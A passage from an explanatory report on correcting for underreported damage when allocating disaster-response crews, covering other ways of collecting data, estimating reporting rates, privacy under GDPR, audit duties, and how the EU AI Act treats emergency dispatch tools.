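The software is also far from ready for use. The study describes its results as prototypes for decision support, and its classifiers for sorting complaints failed on 2020 data not used to train them. In a test on elevator complaints, the department's existing rules scored higher than either of the two main machine-learning methods.

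### Collecting data in other ways

A formula cannot recover details that nobody recorded, such as which house needs a pump. Agencies can reach some of the missing households through other channels, but each of these also has gaps.

| Method | Whom it can add | Whom it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line | People without a smartphone or social-media account | People without a phone signal, or whose language the staff don't speak |
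| Door-to-door assessment | People without power, a phone or an account | People who have left, or who don't open the door |
| Local organisations | People who trust a neighbour or charity more than the city | People outside the organisation's network |
| Outreach | People who didn't know they could report | People who can't report, or see no point in it |

Surveys and interviews are slower than social media, but some researchers in the review by Gopal and colleagues consider them more credible. Both methods can also record undamaged homes, which posts and hotline reports almost never do.

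A local organisation's records can help estimate ψ as well as find people. Volunteers in District B might list 200 flooded households, 20 of which had already contacted the city. This suggests that ψ is about 20/200, or 0.10, and that the city's 150 reports represent about 1,500 flooded households. This estimate assumes that listed households were as likely to report as other flooded households. If the organisation mostly helps people who distrust the city, the estimate of ψ will be too low and the estimate of flooded households will be too high.

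There is little evidence on how much outreach increases reporting. Liu and colleagues suggest advertising but did not test it, and they warn that reporting may be hard to change because it depends on people's access to the system and trust in government. New Yorkers reported damaged trees slightly faster than predicted after Tropical Storm Isaias, which the city's requests for reports may partly explain, as may the storm itself. In *Scaling the Queue*, tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn said they were frustrated when the city acknowledged complaints and then took no visible action. This suggests that an outreach campaign without faster service might have little lasting effect.

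An agency also has to update its corrections after a successful outreach campaign. If the campaign doubles ψ in District B to 0.20, about 300 reports will arrive. Dividing them by the old figure of 0.10 gives 3,000 flooded homes, twice the true number, and leaves District A with only 11 crews. A small random check after each campaign would detect the change in ψ.

Some problems with missing data require only better software. Emergency responders who worked with Gilga and colleagues wanted a system to alert them immediately when a source stops supplying data, and they saw a complete lack of posts as a possible warning sign. Such an alert would at least prompt someone to phone the district.

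### The privacy cost of being counted

Filling gaps in the data means collecting information about people who were missing from the agency's records. Lee and colleagues point out that people who depend on aid have little real freedom to opt out of data collection. The information can also be misused. A map of damaged shops could guide looters, and in a war the locations of hospitals or aid convoys could help an attacker.

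In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even in public posts, and it has no general exception for disasters. To process this data, a public agency needs a legal duty or a public task set out in EU or national law. Gilga and colleagues found that German states differ in what they allow. They conclude that an agency in Hesse can use a general clause in state law, but only for processing that has a limited effect on people's rights. A private relief organisation may need two separate legal grounds, one for helping the people who posted and another for helping everyone else.

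They recommend collecting as little data as possible, anonymising it, deleting it after the emergency and letting people opt out. They also want people to be told, through platforms or text messages, how agencies use their posts and that a post is not an emergency call.

Opting out can create a new gap if some groups do it more than others. An agency can limit this problem by deciding how many crews to send separately from which doors they knock on. The first decision requires only a count for each district, which a random check can supply without names. Only the crew needs the addresses, and only until the work is finished. District counts can still identify someone if a small area has a single report.

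### Audits and the law

Lee and colleagues' roadmap for responsible AI in crises recommends duties for developers and agencies to address these concerns. They based it on published research and three focus groups with 13 experienced practitioners in 2021, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested its proposals in a real crisis.

| Stage | Recommended duty | Use in an allocation tool |
|---|---|---|
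| Before use | Check datasets for imbalance and patterns of missing data | Compare reports per home with a random field check |
| Before use | Compare errors between groups | Test against damage, since a test against reports would hide the gap |
| During use | Show confidence scores and warnings about data quality | Give a range for each district's need and flag districts without reports |
| During use | Log errors and the reasons for decisions | Record the recommended crews, the crews sent and the reason for any change |
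| After use | Arrange regular outside audits of fairness and reliability | Check whether districts with equal damage received equal help |

The roadmap also calls for documenting where data came from and its limitations. For a corrected ranking, this should include the ψ used for each district, its source and date. Lee and colleagues argue that audits need consequences, including the power to stop using a system. They accept that people may have time for only a short explanation during a fast-moving emergency and recommend doing detailed analysis before or after.

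The EU's AI Act will make some duties of this kind compulsory. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or prioritises their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. The Act's requirements for these systems include risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight.

Whether these rules cover a disaster tool depends on what it is meant to do with the data. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes a wildfire system as high-risk if it triggers a dispatch or gives clear recommendations on where to send staff, even when people make the final decision. Software that only transcribes emergency calls or scans social media for early signs of a disaster is outside this category. By that reasoning, a map of flood-related posts would probably be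 outside it too, but a tool that used the same posts to tell fire services which district to visit first would probably be covered. A tool that schedules drain repairs a month later seems unlikely to count as dispatching first responders.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the high-risk rules for emergency dispatch and triage will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that would help developers show they comply are still unfinished.

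The same amendments extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to check, for example, whether a tool works worse for a particular ethnic group. But it would help only with people who appear in the data, so an agency would still need field checks to find out who is missing.
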